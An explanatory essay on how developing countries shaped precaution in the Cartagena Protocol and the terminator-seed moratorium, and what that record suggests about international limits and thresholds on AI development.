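# Developing countries and precaution in biosafety and synthetic biology treaties, and what the record suggests about AI limits

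## What precaution means in treaties and what an AI threshold is

Biosafety rules exist to keep genetically modified organisms from harming people and the natural world. The main international rules come from the Convention on Biological Diversity (the Convention), a 1992 United Nations treaty, and the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (the Protocol), which countries adopted under the Convention in 2000. The Protocol covers trade in living modified organisms, which are living things with a new genetic combination created by modern biotechnology. During the negotiations, most developing countries wanted a precautionary text, one that would let a country protect itself before scientists had settled whether the organisms were dangerous. The African Group, the negotiating bloc of African states, led this effort and largely succeeded.

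Some people argue from this that limits on dangerous AI would be stricter if more countries helped set them. Biosafety gives that argument mixed support. In 1999 the African Group sought precaution on modified organisms, but in 2018, under the same Convention, it opposed a moratorium on gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population.

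Whether including more countries would make AI limits stricter is a separate question from whether it would be fairer. The UN Secretary-General has warned that many nations have had little say in AI decisions that may shape their futures, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, and that is a reason to include them whatever limits they would choose. Wiener and Rogers (2002) offer a usable measure of strictness in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*. They count a rule as more precautionary if it takes effect sooner, before the harm appears, and if it puts tighter limits on whatever may be causing that harm.

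By that measure, Wiener and Rogers could not rank Europe and the United States. Europe was more cautious about modified organisms and hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about new drugs, nuclear energy and mad cow disease in donated blood. None of the five sets of explanations they considered, including trade protectionism, accounted for the whole pattern. Their cases are not direct evidence about developing countries, since both jurisdictions are rich, but they give reason to doubt that any government has a general preference for precaution that holds across technologies.

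### Three forms of precaution

Under the precautionary approach, a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protective action or to bar a state from taking it. Treaty drafters usually start from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a non-binding statement that governments adopted. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite incomplete science as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

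The qualifiers narrow the principle considerably. It applies only when the damage would be serious or irreversible, and the measures have to be worth their cost. States apply the approach "according to their capabilities", so less is expected of poor ones. A government that would rather wait can still argue that the harm is minor or the remedy too expensive, but it can't use incomplete proof as a reason to delay.

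Principle 15 is the standard example of the weak form of precaution, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Wiener and Rogers point out that this form leaves open what a government should do, since decision-makers never have full certainty. The essay *Precautions & nature*, which is critical of the precautionary principle, describes weak versions as ones to which no reasonable person could object. They are therefore easy to agree on, and a state that accepts one has promised very little about any particular technology.

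The permissive form of precaution lets a state refuse a technology under uncertainty. Article 10 of the Cartagena Protocol has the clearest example. An importing country that lacks the science to say how a modified maize seed would affect its wild plants may still turn the shipment away to avoid the possible damage. It may also let the seed in, so two neighbours can reach opposite decisions on the same evidence and both comply. Wiener and Rogers describe a more demanding middle version, in which uncertainty is a positive reason to act and precautionary measures *should* follow, whereas the Protocol only permits them.

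The strong form requires the maker of a technology to show that it is safe before using it. In 1998 some 35 people from North America and Europe, among them scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, met at the Wingspread conference and agreed that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity and not on the public. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces their statement. Under this rule, a company would have to show that a new pesticide is safe before selling it.

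The Encyclopedia takes shifting the burden of proof to mean that the maker has to show safety to a set standard, where previously an opponent had to show harm to a set standard. How demanding this is depends almost entirely on the standard. Critics often take it to mean proof of absolute safety, which no one could supply. The burden also affects how much anyone learns about the risks, because a company that must demonstrate safety has a reason to run tests, while one that may sell until someone else demonstrates harm has a reason not to.

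A harder objection is that caution can itself do damage. Regulators can expose people to harm by wrongly approving a product, but they can also deprive people of benefits such as better health or a cleaner environment by wrongly blocking one. Wiener and Rogers note that the strong form of precaution could defeat itself for this reason, because a ban is also a human activity and its proposer would have to prove it safe. A government can therefore vote against a moratorium and still consider itself careful if it sees more danger in going without a technology than in using it.

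### How the Convention takes decisions

The United Nations' treaty record for the Convention lists 196 parties. The United States is not among them because it signed on 4 June 1993, the last day the Convention was open for signature, but never ratified it. A more recent list, AMPEID's *United States of America*, still shows the country as a signatory to the Convention and a non-party to the Protocol.

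The parties meet every two years as the Conference of the Parties (COP). Under the Convention's *Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Conference of the Parties*, each party has one vote, and a simple majority settles procedural matters. For matters of substance, the draft rules called for parties to seek consensus and, if that failed, decide by a two-thirds vote. Governments never agreed to this, so the COP adopted the rules without that paragraph, which remains in square brackets to show that its wording is not agreed. With no agreed rule for voting on substance, the COP works by consensus, which means a decision passes when no party formally objects.

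Under consensus, adding countries to a negotiation may not move the result toward what most of them want, because each new member is one more possible objector. Consensus also favours whatever is already in place. A moratorium can be adopted only if no party objects, and once adopted, it can be lifted only on the same condition. A blocked proposal may still return, because any agenda item that a meeting leaves unfinished goes automatically onto the agenda of the next ordinary meeting.

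Parties can act through the Convention in two main ways. They can negotiate a protocol, a separate treaty that binds only the states that join it. They have done this three times, most recently in 2010. Or they can adopt a COP decision, which is addressed to all parties and needs no ratification, but usually "urges" or "invites" them to act and carries no penalty. A moratorium under the Convention is a decision of this kind. COP 17, which closed in Yerevan on 31 October 2026, produced nearly 50 decisions, including ones on synthetic biology and on risk assessment of living modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

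Lawyers disagree about how binding such decisions are. Camenzuli reviewed the powers of treaty conferences and found the legal status of their decisions unclear. Wiersema, in *The New International Law Makers*, argues that the decisions should generally be read together with the treaty. Parties already have duties under the treaty text, and consensus decisions "thicken" those duties by adding detail. On Wiersema's view, a moratorium is more than a request but much weaker than a prohibition a court can enforce. Tsioumani and Rabitz examined recent COP outcomes on biotechnology and found a shift toward less stringent content and weaker institutions.

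As a non-party, the United States can attend the COP as an observer and speak when the President of the meeting invites it to, unless a third of the parties present object. It cannot vote or formally block a consensus. It took part in the Protocol negotiations alongside other large crop exporters but did not join the Protocol. The biosafety record therefore partly reflects what other countries could agree on while a leading biotechnology power remained free to ignore the agreement. This matters when using that record to predict AI rules, because many of the leading AI developers are American.

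### What an AI threshold is

An AI threshold is a stated level of capability, computing power or risk at which an AI developer must add safeguards, seek approval or stop. Some thresholds are law, some are company policy, and some are proposals.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A developer whose model crosses this threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but does not have to stop. These duties have applied since August 2025. Lawmakers like to base thresholds on computing power because developers can count it and can estimate it before training begins. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and as training methods improve, a model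 below the threshold can do what once took a model above it.

Capability thresholds are set directly on a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI has one in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on such abilities. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes the rule, which is to "halt further development" of models above a "critical" level of skill at cyberattack until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The *Global Call* also reports that OpenAI's own assessment in 2025 rated its newest frontier models high risk for the misuse of biology. OpenAI wrote the rule, rates its own models against it and can amend it.

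The Global Call is a campaign for thresholds that governments would set together. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. They launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning outright prohibitions, with robust enforcement. One of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, because they say scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions. Red lines are among the topics of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but in early December 2026 an enforceable international agreement was still only a proposal.

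Governments could make thresholds like these stricter by lowering the number, attaching a heavier consequence to crossing it, or applying it to more developers. They could also agree to precaution in its weak form without setting a threshold. A great many governments would probably sign a declaration that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for inaction, but signing it would not commit them to a threshold of 10^25 operations or any other figure.

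### Import controls and development limits

Rules on a risky technology also differ in whom they restrain. An import control lets a country refuse the technology at its own border, while a development limit restrains the maker wherever it works.

The Protocol is mostly an import control. Its objective, in Article 1, is safe transfer, handling and use, "specifically focusing on transboundary movements". Article 2 also gives parties a general duty that covers how they develop modified organisms at home. But developing countries fought for the power to refuse a shipment, which a country can do without persuading anyone else that the shipment is dangerous. The exporter loses one market but can still grow and sell the same seed elsewhere.

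A development limit requires much more than an import control. It works only if the states where the developers are based accept it. It also applies inside countries that would have liked to go ahead, including developing countries with their own research plans. A government that mainly wants to keep the choice in its own hands would therefore support import controls and resist development limits, and the two positions would be consistent. Its support for the Protocol would look like support for strict rules in general until someone proposed a moratorium.

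AI rules include both import controls and development limits. The EU's compute threshold works partly like an import control, since it applies to developers anywhere who put their models on the European market, but not to those who stay out. Few countries have a market large enough for their refusal to matter much to a developer. OpenAI's halt rule and the proposed ban on self-improving systems are development limits.

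An import control also gives poor protection against the gravest risks. A customs officer can stop a sack of seed, but people reach AI models over the internet, and anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it run. More important, the harms that most worry the Global Call's signatories, such as engineered pandemics, can reach a country that has refused every foreign AI system. Gene drives raise a similar difficulty, because a modified mosquito can cross a border without an importer.

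The Protocol is thus fairly good evidence that developing countries will fight for a right to refuse, but much weaker evidence that they would vote to restrain makers everywhere. The Convention's moratoria are closer to the AI case, though even they rest on decisions that carry no penalties and do not cover the United States.

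## The Cartagena Protocol: how developing countries won a right to refuse imports

The Protocol grew out of an argument that governments left unsettled in 1992. Developing countries wanted the Convention to lead to a separate treaty on modified organisms, and richer countries resisted. As a compromise, Article 19.3 of the Convention committed the parties to "consider the need for" such a treaty, including a procedure called advance informed agreement. Under this procedure, an exporter would have to notify a country and wait for its decision before first sending a modified organism there.

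### From Jakarta to the first drafts

The United States thought a treaty unnecessary. Pomerance (2000), who directed US policy on the talks at the State Department until 1999, explains why in *The Biosafety Protocol*. After ten years of experience, American officials saw no reason to think that modified organisms were a significant threat to the environment. They suggested that the Convention spend its money first on something like invasive species, whose damage nobody disputed.

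In July 1995 government experts met in Madrid to see what they could agree on. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety* (1999), which reports on UN environmental talks, all the experts favoured advance informed agreement, risk assessment and help for countries that lacked expertise. Only some wanted the treaty to deal with socio-economic effects, liability for damage or finance.

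That November, COP 2 in Jakarta agreed to negotiate a protocol "specifically focusing on transboundary movement". The parties chose this phrase to end a dispute over scope, and it made import controls the likely result before anyone had drafted an article.

A working group under Veit Koester of Denmark first met in Aarhus in July 1996 and wrote little. Two meetings in Montreal in 1997 produced a single draft, and actual negotiations began in February 1998. By the end of August 1998 delegates had cut the draft from 45 articles to 40, but 13 of those were still entirely in square brackets. Pomerance partly blames the choice of delegates. Environment officials dominated the early sessions, although the treaty would also affect trade, farming and food, and many governments had announced positions without working out their implications.

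### The five blocs

Countries had formed five blocs by the time the talks reached Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. The largest was the Like-Minded Group, made up of China and the G-77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, except for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Those three had joined Australia, Canada and the United States in the Miami Group, which took its name from a meeting in Miami in the summer of 1998. The European Union and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe each formed a bloc. The fifth, the Compromise Group, consisted of Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland, and a later history of the talks from the Convention on Biological Diversity also lists Singapore and New Zealand.

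A country's exports were a better guide to its position than its wealth, and crop figures explain much of why certain countries joined the exporters. In 1998 the United States had 74% of the world's area of modified crops, Argentina 15%, Canada 10% and Australia 1%, according to industry data in *Advance Informed Agreement* (Gupta 2001), a study of the dispute over grounds for refusing imports. Chile and Uruguay were not on the list of growers, but both exported farm goods. China, with less than 1% of the area, stayed with the Like-Minded Group, though it warned at Cartagena against creating barriers to trade.

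### What the African Group asked for

Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, the head of Ethiopia's Environmental Protection Authority, chaired the African Group and was a leading spokesman for the Like-Minded Group. His main demand was that advance informed agreement apply before the first shipment of every living modified organism, whatever its use. Under his proposal, an importing country could then waive the procedure for grain.

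The list also included organisms in transit or in use inside laboratories and factories, and "products thereof", meaning processed goods made from modified organisms. Under these proposals, importers could act on precaution and weigh socio-economic effects, and there would be rules on who pays for damage. Many developing countries also wanted to ban trade in modified organisms with states outside the treaty, which they thought would encourage those states to join.

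Weak administration was one reason for these demands. Many developing countries had few people able to assess a modified crop, and at Cartagena they objected to any rule that let a shipment proceed without explicit consent. They feared that a bureaucratic error, such as an unanswered letter, could let in unapproved seed. *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations*, which Egziabher wrote after Cartagena, also objects that a country that had to run its own field trials would often need longer than the draft's deadlines allowed.

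Geography was another reason. A campaign briefing from GMWatch argued that because most food crops come from the tropics, modified varieties grown there are more likely to cross-pollinate with wild relatives. Central and South America, for instance, have hundreds of native tomato varieties. The briefing also repeats a report that a modified tomato went into field trials in the region without the authorities' knowledge. If true, this would help explain why governments wanted written notice.

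Many developing countries also distrusted the industry. IISD's 2021 review *Biosafety* observes that companies had concentrated on a few crops suited to the farms and markets of rich countries, which led people to ask whether the technology served private profit more than the public good. Gupta reports fears that farmers would depend on foreign firms for seed and that modified crops would undercut traditional livelihoods.

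These economic worries may have mattered more than the official record shows. Gupta found that India's main concern about importing modified commodities was socio-economic, but that Indian officials talked about risks to biodiversity and health in the negotiations because those were the arguments others would listen to. Some of what looks like environmental precaution in the record was probably an effort to protect farmers.

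### The exporters' case

The Miami Group accepted advance informed agreement for organisms meant for release, such as seed for planting or live fish, because those could affect biodiversity. It objected to extending the procedure to grain on its way to a mill. Pomerance warns that each shipment could have needed a permit, and that the staff and money required could have made it harder for a poor country to obtain food. Developing countries might also become exporters of modified crops and would then face the same burdens.

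The second part of the case was trade law. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on health and plant-protection measures requires countries to have a scientific justification for restricting imports. If the evidence is insufficient, a country may restrict imports provisionally, but it has to look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Miami Group wanted a "savings clause" stating that the Protocol left such obligations unchanged. All the negotiators had said early on that they did not intend to change them, so when the EU refused to put this in writing, the exporters suspected that it meant to get around the rules.

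They also suspected that precaution could be used to disguise protectionism. A government under pressure from its farmers could cite an uncertain risk and close its market, and exporters would have no agreed test for challenging the decision. One American delegate told Gupta that the precautionary approach in the Rio Declaration was "so wide-open that you can drive a truck through it". On this view, sound science was the only standard that could apply equally to everyone.

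The practical objection was a good one, because exporters mix grain from many farms and can hardly trace each kernel. The appeal to sound science was less convincing, because scientists disagreed about how to test modified foods. The Miami Group also argued that governments could already refuse imports under their own laws. That was true of Canada or the EU, but it was little help to a country with no such law and nobody to prepare the scientific case the WTO would expect.

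### The collapse at Cartagena

The working group's last session opened on 14 February 1999 with 138 governments present and 30 articles unresolved. After four days Koester proposed his own text. It limited advance informed agreement to organisms intended for release into the environment, which left out grain, and Egziabher complained that it weakened the procedure "almost to non-existence". The working group forwarded the text to the full meeting on 22 February even though more than 50 countries had reservations. Many of them objected to the secrecy of the drafting, and Mauritius said the text had been thrust down delegates' throats.

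Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who presided over the full meeting, then tried seating just ten spokespeople around a table, including four from the Like-Minded Group and two from the Miami Group, and let other delegates watch. There the Like-Minded Group made an offer, recorded in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1999). It would drop several demands, including precaution in risk assessment, a developed article on liability and broader socio-economic grounds for refusing imports. In return, it wanted advance informed agreement to cover all modified organisms, though importers could waive it for grain.

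The other blocs did not agree to the exchange. Although the offer was a bargaining move, it is some of the best evidence of what developing countries cared about most. They were ready to trade some precautionary language for the power to decide on each organism themselves.

The EU then proposed a package that postponed the question of grain until the treaty was in force. It also deleted the savings clause and the paragraph that would have let an importer prohibit an organism without full scientific certainty. The Like-Minded Group, the Central and Eastern Europeans and the Compromise Group all supported an amended version. The Miami Group did not, and because all its members except the United States were parties, its refusal prevented a consensus. The meeting broke up before dawn on 24 February.

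Precaution cannot have caused the talks to fail, because the Miami Group wanted to delete the same paragraph. The remaining disagreements were about grain, shipping documents and trade law. GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, claimed that a treaty covering only seeds would miss 90% of the trade in modified organisms. It quotes Egziabher's closing verdict: "All agreed, all compromised, but for one small group of countries." Pomerance summarized the American position as "no agreement is preferable to a bad agreement".

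### Vienna and Montreal

Mayr kept the blocs talking. In Vienna in September 1999, two spokespeople from each bloc sat at a round table and agreed on some basic concepts for handling grain and for the treaty's relation to trade law. Mayr drew coloured stuffed animals from a bag to decide who spoke first, which delegates found both funny and fair. The political setting was also changing, as European consumers protested against modified food and an attempt in Seattle to set up a WTO working group on biotechnology failed. Some delegates had feared the group would take over the trade questions.

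The final round began in Montreal in January 2000, with 133 governments attending. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) covers it day by day. Grain got a separate, lighter procedure based on a paper by Mayr. On precaution, the Miami Group argued that mentions in the preamble, the objective and the risk assessment annex were enough. Every other bloc wanted an operative clause in the article on import decisions, including the EU, which had proposed deleting it eleven months earlier. The Like-Minded Group said that a mention in the preamble alone would be unacceptable.

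The last dispute was over the documents that would accompany shipments of modified grain. Exporters worried about the cost of identifying it in mixed cargoes, which they would face immediately, while legal arguments about precaution could go on for years. Delegates agreed that documents would state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms, and adopted the Protocol at 4:50 in the morning on 29 January. It entered into force on 11 September 2003. In *When elephants fight over GMOs*, Egziabher (2003) describes this as the quiet arrival of an agreement with immense implications for developing countries.

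### A shipment of seed

Suppose a company in one member country wants to sell modified maize seed to farmers in another. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) requires the exporting government to first notify the importing country's authorities in writing, or to make the company do so. The notice must describe the genetic change, the quantity and intended use of the seed, and the places where the crop originated. It must also include an existing risk assessment and disclose any ban in the exporting country. The exporting country's law must require this information to be accurate.

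If the notice arrives on 1 March, the importing country has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge it. In its reply, the country states whether it will use the Protocol's procedure or its own law, which must be consistent with the Protocol. Within the same 90 days, it must also tell the company whether the seed can be imported only with the country's written consent or after at least 90 days without further consent.

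On the first track, the importing country must decide within 270 days of the notice, so by 26 November. It can approve the seed, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information, in which case the days spent waiting don't count toward the 270, or extend the deadline by a stated period. It must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval. The decision must rest on a risk assessment, which the country may require the exporter to carry out and pay for.

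Under Articles 9 and 10, an importing country's silence at either deadline does not count as consent, so the exporter cannot ship the seed if the country never answers. Seed can enter without a specific approval only if the country has already allowed it in writing. An earlier draft would have let the exporter proceed when no reply came in time. Negotiators removed that language at Cartagena, which addressed developing countries' concern about unanswered letters.

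The procedure covers only the first intentional shipment. An approval states how it applies to later imports of the same seed. The country may change its decision at any time based on new scientific information, but it must give its reasons within 30 days. The exporter can ask for a review if circumstances change or new evidence appears, and the country has 90 days to respond.

### A shipment of grain

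Article 11 sets a different procedure for grain for milling. No one has to notify the importing country about the cargo. Instead, a government that approves a modified crop for domestic use must post the details on the Biosafety Clearing-House, a shared database, within 15 days if the crop may be exported as food or feed. Other governments can then ask for more information.

An importing country with its own biosafety law can refuse the grain under that law, provided the law is consistent with the Protocol's objective. A developing country without such a law can announce through the database that it will assess the risks of first imports and then decide on them within 270 days. If it fails to decide, its silence implies neither consent nor refusal, so the status of the cargo is unclear. The ship's documents must state that the load "may contain" modified organisms not intended for release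 into the environment, and must give a contact for further information.

The importing country can therefore keep the grain out, but it has to act first. It is protected from unwanted seed even if its officials do nothing, but for grain someone has to watch the database, and the government needs a law or a declaration in place before the ship arrives. This is hardest for the countries with the fewest staff. The distinction between seed and grain is also partly a legal one, because a kernel sold for milling will usually grow if a farmer plants it. Developing countries had argued similarly at Cartagena that any modified organism could escape during transport, whatever its intended use.

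If the grain comes from the United States, a non-party, the trade need only be consistent with the Protocol's objective. But the importing country's own law still applies, and Pomerance accepted that American exporters would have to meet the import requirements of countries that joined the Protocol.

### Precaution, science and trade law in the text

Article 10.6 gives countries the right to refuse imports under uncertainty, and Article 11.8 repeats it for grain. A lack of scientific certainty about how much harm an organism might do "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate" to avoid or minimise it. This is stronger in one respect than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, because it drops the conditions about serious damage and cost. It also sets no deadline for reviewing a refusal, whereas the WTO rules set one in general terms.

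The EU, developing countries and environmental groups praised the clause as the first working precaution provision in a global environmental agreement, while Miami Group delegates maintained that it went no further than the WTO already allowed. Gupta shows how the wording could support the Miami Group. The clause refers to uncertainty about the *extent* of a harm, so a lawyer could argue that a country must first have scientific evidence that some harm exists. The broader reading fits the clause's purpose better, because the clause refers only to "potential" harm throughout, but the drafters did not rule out the narrow one.

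Annex III sets out how to assess the risk. Assessors identify the organism's new traits, estimate the likelihood and severity of any harm, and use these to judge the overall risk and recommend whether it is acceptable. They assess each case separately, using sound science, and compare the organism with its unmodified parent. Under the annex, a lack of scientific knowledge does not necessarily show a particular level of risk or an absence of risk. Where the risk remains uncertain, the country may ask for more information or allow the organism in and monitor it.

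Article 26, on socio-economic considerations, is much narrower than developing countries wanted. A country may take account of them only where they arise from an organism's effect on biodiversity, and only in ways consistent with its other international obligations. It could probably consider the harm to a community if a modified crop wiped out local varieties the community depended on, but probably not farmers' dependence on a foreign seed company alone. Egziabher had called the draft article useless because it deferred to other treaties, which in practice meant trade law, but that wording stayed in the final text.

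Three clauses in the preamble address trade law. The first states that trade and environmental agreements should support each other. The second states that the Protocol does not imply a "change in the rights and obligations" of parties under existing treaties, and the third that the second is "not intended to subordinate" the Protocol to those treaties. Exporters could cite the second clause and importers the third. This wording allowed countries to adopt the text, but it did not settle what would happen if a refusal came before a WTO panel.

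### What developing countries won and lost

The table compares the final text with the demands Ethiopia put on record at Cartagena and other demands many developing countries made in the talks. Not every developing country backed every demand. Egziabher mentions that a few members of the Like-Minded Group disagreed about processed products and trade with non-parties.

| Demand | What the Protocol provides | Result |
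|---|---|---|
| Importer decides before the first shipment of seed | Articles 7 to 10 require a decision, and silence is not consent | Won |
| Precaution in the working articles | Articles 10.6 and 11.8 let importers decide under uncertainty | Won, though its reach is in dispute |
| Exporter pays for risk assessment | Article 15 lets the importing country require this | Won |
| Same procedure for grain | Article 11 offers a lighter one that depends on the importer acting | Diluted |
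| Human health as a primary aim | Parties take health "also into account" when judging harm to biodiversity | Diluted |
| Socio-economic grounds for refusal | Article 26 accepts them only through effects on biodiversity | Diluted |
| No deference to trade law | Preamble clauses point both ways | Diluted |
| Labels on packages | Article 18 requires shipping documents, with "may contain" for grain | Diluted |
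| Rules on liability | Article 27 starts a process with a four-year target | Postponed |
| Same procedure for transit and contained use | Article 6 exempts both, though countries may regulate them | Lost |
| Full coverage of processed products | They appear only in provisions on information and risk assessment | Lost |
| Ban on trade with non-parties | Article 24 allows trade consistent with the objective | Lost |
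| No article protecting confidential information | Article 21 protects it, with four exceptions | Lost |

The clear wins mostly concern the importing country's power to refuse imports. Demands that would have put wider duties on exporters, such as liability or a ban on trade with non-parties, were much less successful. Many delegates at Cartagena also supported a paragraph on phasing out or banning particular organisms, which specifically mentioned those carrying antibiotic-resistance genes. Koester's draft omitted this paragraph, which was the proposal closest to a development limit.

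Egziabher's side did keep the general duty in Article 2, which applies to domestic producers and which the Miami Group had wanted to delete. But each government decides for itself what that duty requires.

### How much was due to Europe

There would probably have been no protocol without developing countries. They had pressed for one since the talks on the Convention, against opposition from richer countries, and they made up most of the states that wanted a say over imports. The EU needed a treaty less because it already had its own law on releasing modified organisms. The rule on silence also addressed a problem that mattered most to countries with small administrations.

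European support seems to have decided much of the rest. Gupta judges that the fight over precaution was mainly between the EU and the Miami Group, while developing countries cared most about socio-economic grounds. Precaution was set to be cut from the working articles in February 1999, when the EU was willing to drop it, but it survived in January 2000 after the EU defended it. The EU did little to support socio-economic grounds, and they ended up heavily qualified.

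Egziabher had noticed the problem early, writing in his account of Cartagena that the Europeans often sounded like the Like-Minded Group but usually reacted like the Miami Group. He lists contained use, transit, medicines and confidentiality among the issues on which the two rich blocs together opposed developing countries, and developing countries lost on all of them. After Montreal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2000) reported that the Community had reached all its main objectives.

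The comparison cannot show exactly how much each side contributed, because the positions moved together and delegates made the final trades in private. The Miami Group also had its own reasons to settle, having kept grain out of the main procedure and gained a clause on existing trade rights. Still, developing countries gained little through numbers alone. On liability, the EU preferred to postpone the matter and the Miami Group wanted no regime at all, so a bloc that GRAIN put at 130 countries won only a promise of further talks.

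## The moratorium on sterile "terminator" seeds

Four months after adopting the Protocol, governments at COP 5 in Nairobi recommended a halt to a technology that makes a crop's seeds sterile, producing what campaigners called terminator seeds. Many developing countries had pressed for a ban. They had just won the right to refuse imports in the Protocol, but the Nairobi decision recommends that no party approve the seeds, even those made by its own companies, so it is closer to a limit on development.

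### How the seeds were meant to work

The official name for terminator technology is genetic use restriction technology. The best-known version appears in US patent 5,723,765, which the seed company Delta & Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture obtained in March 1998. It adds three genes to the plant. The first makes a toxin that kills the embryo inside a seed, but a stretch of DNA blocks this gene. The second makes an enzyme that can cut out the block, and the third keeps the second switched off. While the second gene is off, the company can breed as much fertile seed as it likes.

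Just before sale, the company treats the seed with a chemical, such as the antibiotic tetracycline, that stops the third gene from working. The enzyme then removes the block. The toxin gene works only late in a new seed's development, so the farmer's crop grows normally and produces grain, but the grain will not sprout. A related technology leaves the seeds fertile and turns on a useful trait only if the farmer sprays the crop with the company's own chemical.

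Other companies soon had similar patents. In 1999 ETC Group, a Canadian-based campaign organisation then called RAFI, counted at least 31, held by more than a dozen companies and institutes. Monsanto, now part of Bayer, bought Delta & Pine Land in 2006, according to CBAN, a Canadian network critical of genetic engineering.

Farmers who usually save part of each harvest for planting would have had to buy seed every year if they switched to terminator varieties. ECO (2006), a newsletter for campaigners at the Convention's meetings, put the number of people who depend on farm-saved seed at 1.4 billion. ETC Group, a campaign group, estimated the extra cost at $276 million a year for soybeans in Argentina and $191 million a year for wheat in Pakistan (Osava 2006, *Terminator Seeds Suffer Defeat at Global Conference*). The real cost would have depended on how many farmers planted the seed. Farmers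 could have avoided it as long as ordinary seed was on sale, but farmers' groups replied that a few large companies were buying up the smaller ones, so the choice might disappear.

Campaigners also warned that the crops could sterilise other plants. Pollen from the crops could make some of the seed in a neighbour's field sterile, but a plant whose seeds all die cannot pass the trait on, so sterility would be unlikely to spread far. The more realistic worry was that the sterility system would fail. Third World Network's *Renewed calls to ban 'Terminator Technology'* points out that one of the genes could stop working, or the genes could separate when the plants reproduced.

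If the system worked, it could have kept modified genes out of other crops. Leahy (2005), in *Ban Endures on Terminator Seeds*, quotes Manjit Misra, a seed scientist at Iowa State University, on an American accident in which experimental maize containing a pig vaccine protein sprouted in a soybean field the following season. About 14 million kilograms of soybeans had to be destroyed. Misra thought sterile seed would have prevented this. He also argued that companies would not invest in new varieties unless they could stop farmers from replanting them, the restriction that developing countries objected to.

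### The decision of 2000

In May 1998, within weeks of the patent, the Convention's COP 4 asked its scientific advisory body whether such technology would affect biodiversity. The text of the request, which ETC Group (1998) reproduced, cited the patent by number. When the advisers met in Montreal in June 1999, Norway proposed a moratorium on field trials and sales, with support from India, Kenya, Peru, Portugal and a dozen other countries.

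The meeting could not agree on the moratorium. In *US thwarts moratorium on terminator technology*, Nijar blames the United States, which attended as an observer. The advisers said only that any country could impose its own moratorium. New Zealand would not accept even this unless the text referred to "uncontained" trials. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists Cameroon, India, Mexico, the Philippines and Suriname among the countries that opposed this change, along with Norway and Germany.

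At COP 5 in May 2000, India, Kenya, Malawi, the Philippines and Tanzania called for a complete ban, according to ETC Group's *Despite Mounting Opposition from Southern nations, delegates at the Biodiversity Convention fail* (2000). The meeting instead adopted a conditional recommendation, in paragraph 23 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decision COP V/5*. Parties should not approve the products for field testing until "appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". They should not approve them for commercial use until scientists have openly assessed the effects on ecology, society and the economy, biodiversity, food security and health, and have validated the conditions for "safe and beneficial use".

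This is the strong form of precaution. The paragraph justifies the halt by the lack of reliable data and keeps the products off the market until someone shows that they are safe. It also gives socio-economic effects the same standing as ecological ones, which developing countries had failed to achieve in the Protocol that January. The exporters probably found this easier to accept in a recommendation than in a treaty that could affect their trade. The COP also asked parties to study the technology's possible benefits, including whether sterile seeds could limit the spread of modified genes.

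### How a moratorium works without penalties

In paragraph 23, the COP "recommends" what parties "should" do, without using the word "moratorium". A party that ignored the recommendation would face no penalty. The COP also did not name anyone to judge when the data were good enough, so a government could decide for itself that they were. Britain's environment department came close to doing so when it said it would examine applications for trials case by case, as GMWatch's *Seeds of doubt on terminator* reports.

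Any effect therefore has to come through national regulators. In most countries a company needs a permit before it can plant a modified crop outdoors, and the moratorium decision is addressed to the governments that issue these permits. A ministry can cite the decision, which every party accepted, to justify refusing a permit, and if it approves one, it will have to defend that choice to the other parties at the next COP.

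The consensus rule had kept developing countries from getting a full ban in 2000, but afterwards it let them block any withdrawal of the recommendation. Opponents of the moratorium had to look for a way to loosen it without repealing it.

### The push for case-by-case assessment

Developing countries were divided at first. When the scientific advisers met in November 2003, Argentina and Brazil joined Canada and New Zealand in delaying an expert report on how the technology would affect small farmers and indigenous communities. The four governments said the report lacked scientific rigour. ETC Group's *Terminator Technology Debate Hijacked in Montreal* (2003) objected that the experts' task had been to examine social effects, since others had already done a scientific assessment.

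In Bangkok in February 2005, ETC Group obtained documents in which Canada instructed its negotiators to "block consensus" on anything but Canada's proposal, which the group said would allow the testing and sale of terminator seeds. In The Western Producer's *Terminator gene ban thwarted*, Canadian official Stephen Yarrow called this a gross distortion and said Canada only wanted scientists to be able to evaluate the technology. African countries, Peru, the Philippines, Austria and Switzerland opposed the Canadian proposal. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 February 2005* (2005), the meeting could not agree on the expert report and recommended that the COP reaffirm the 2000 decision.

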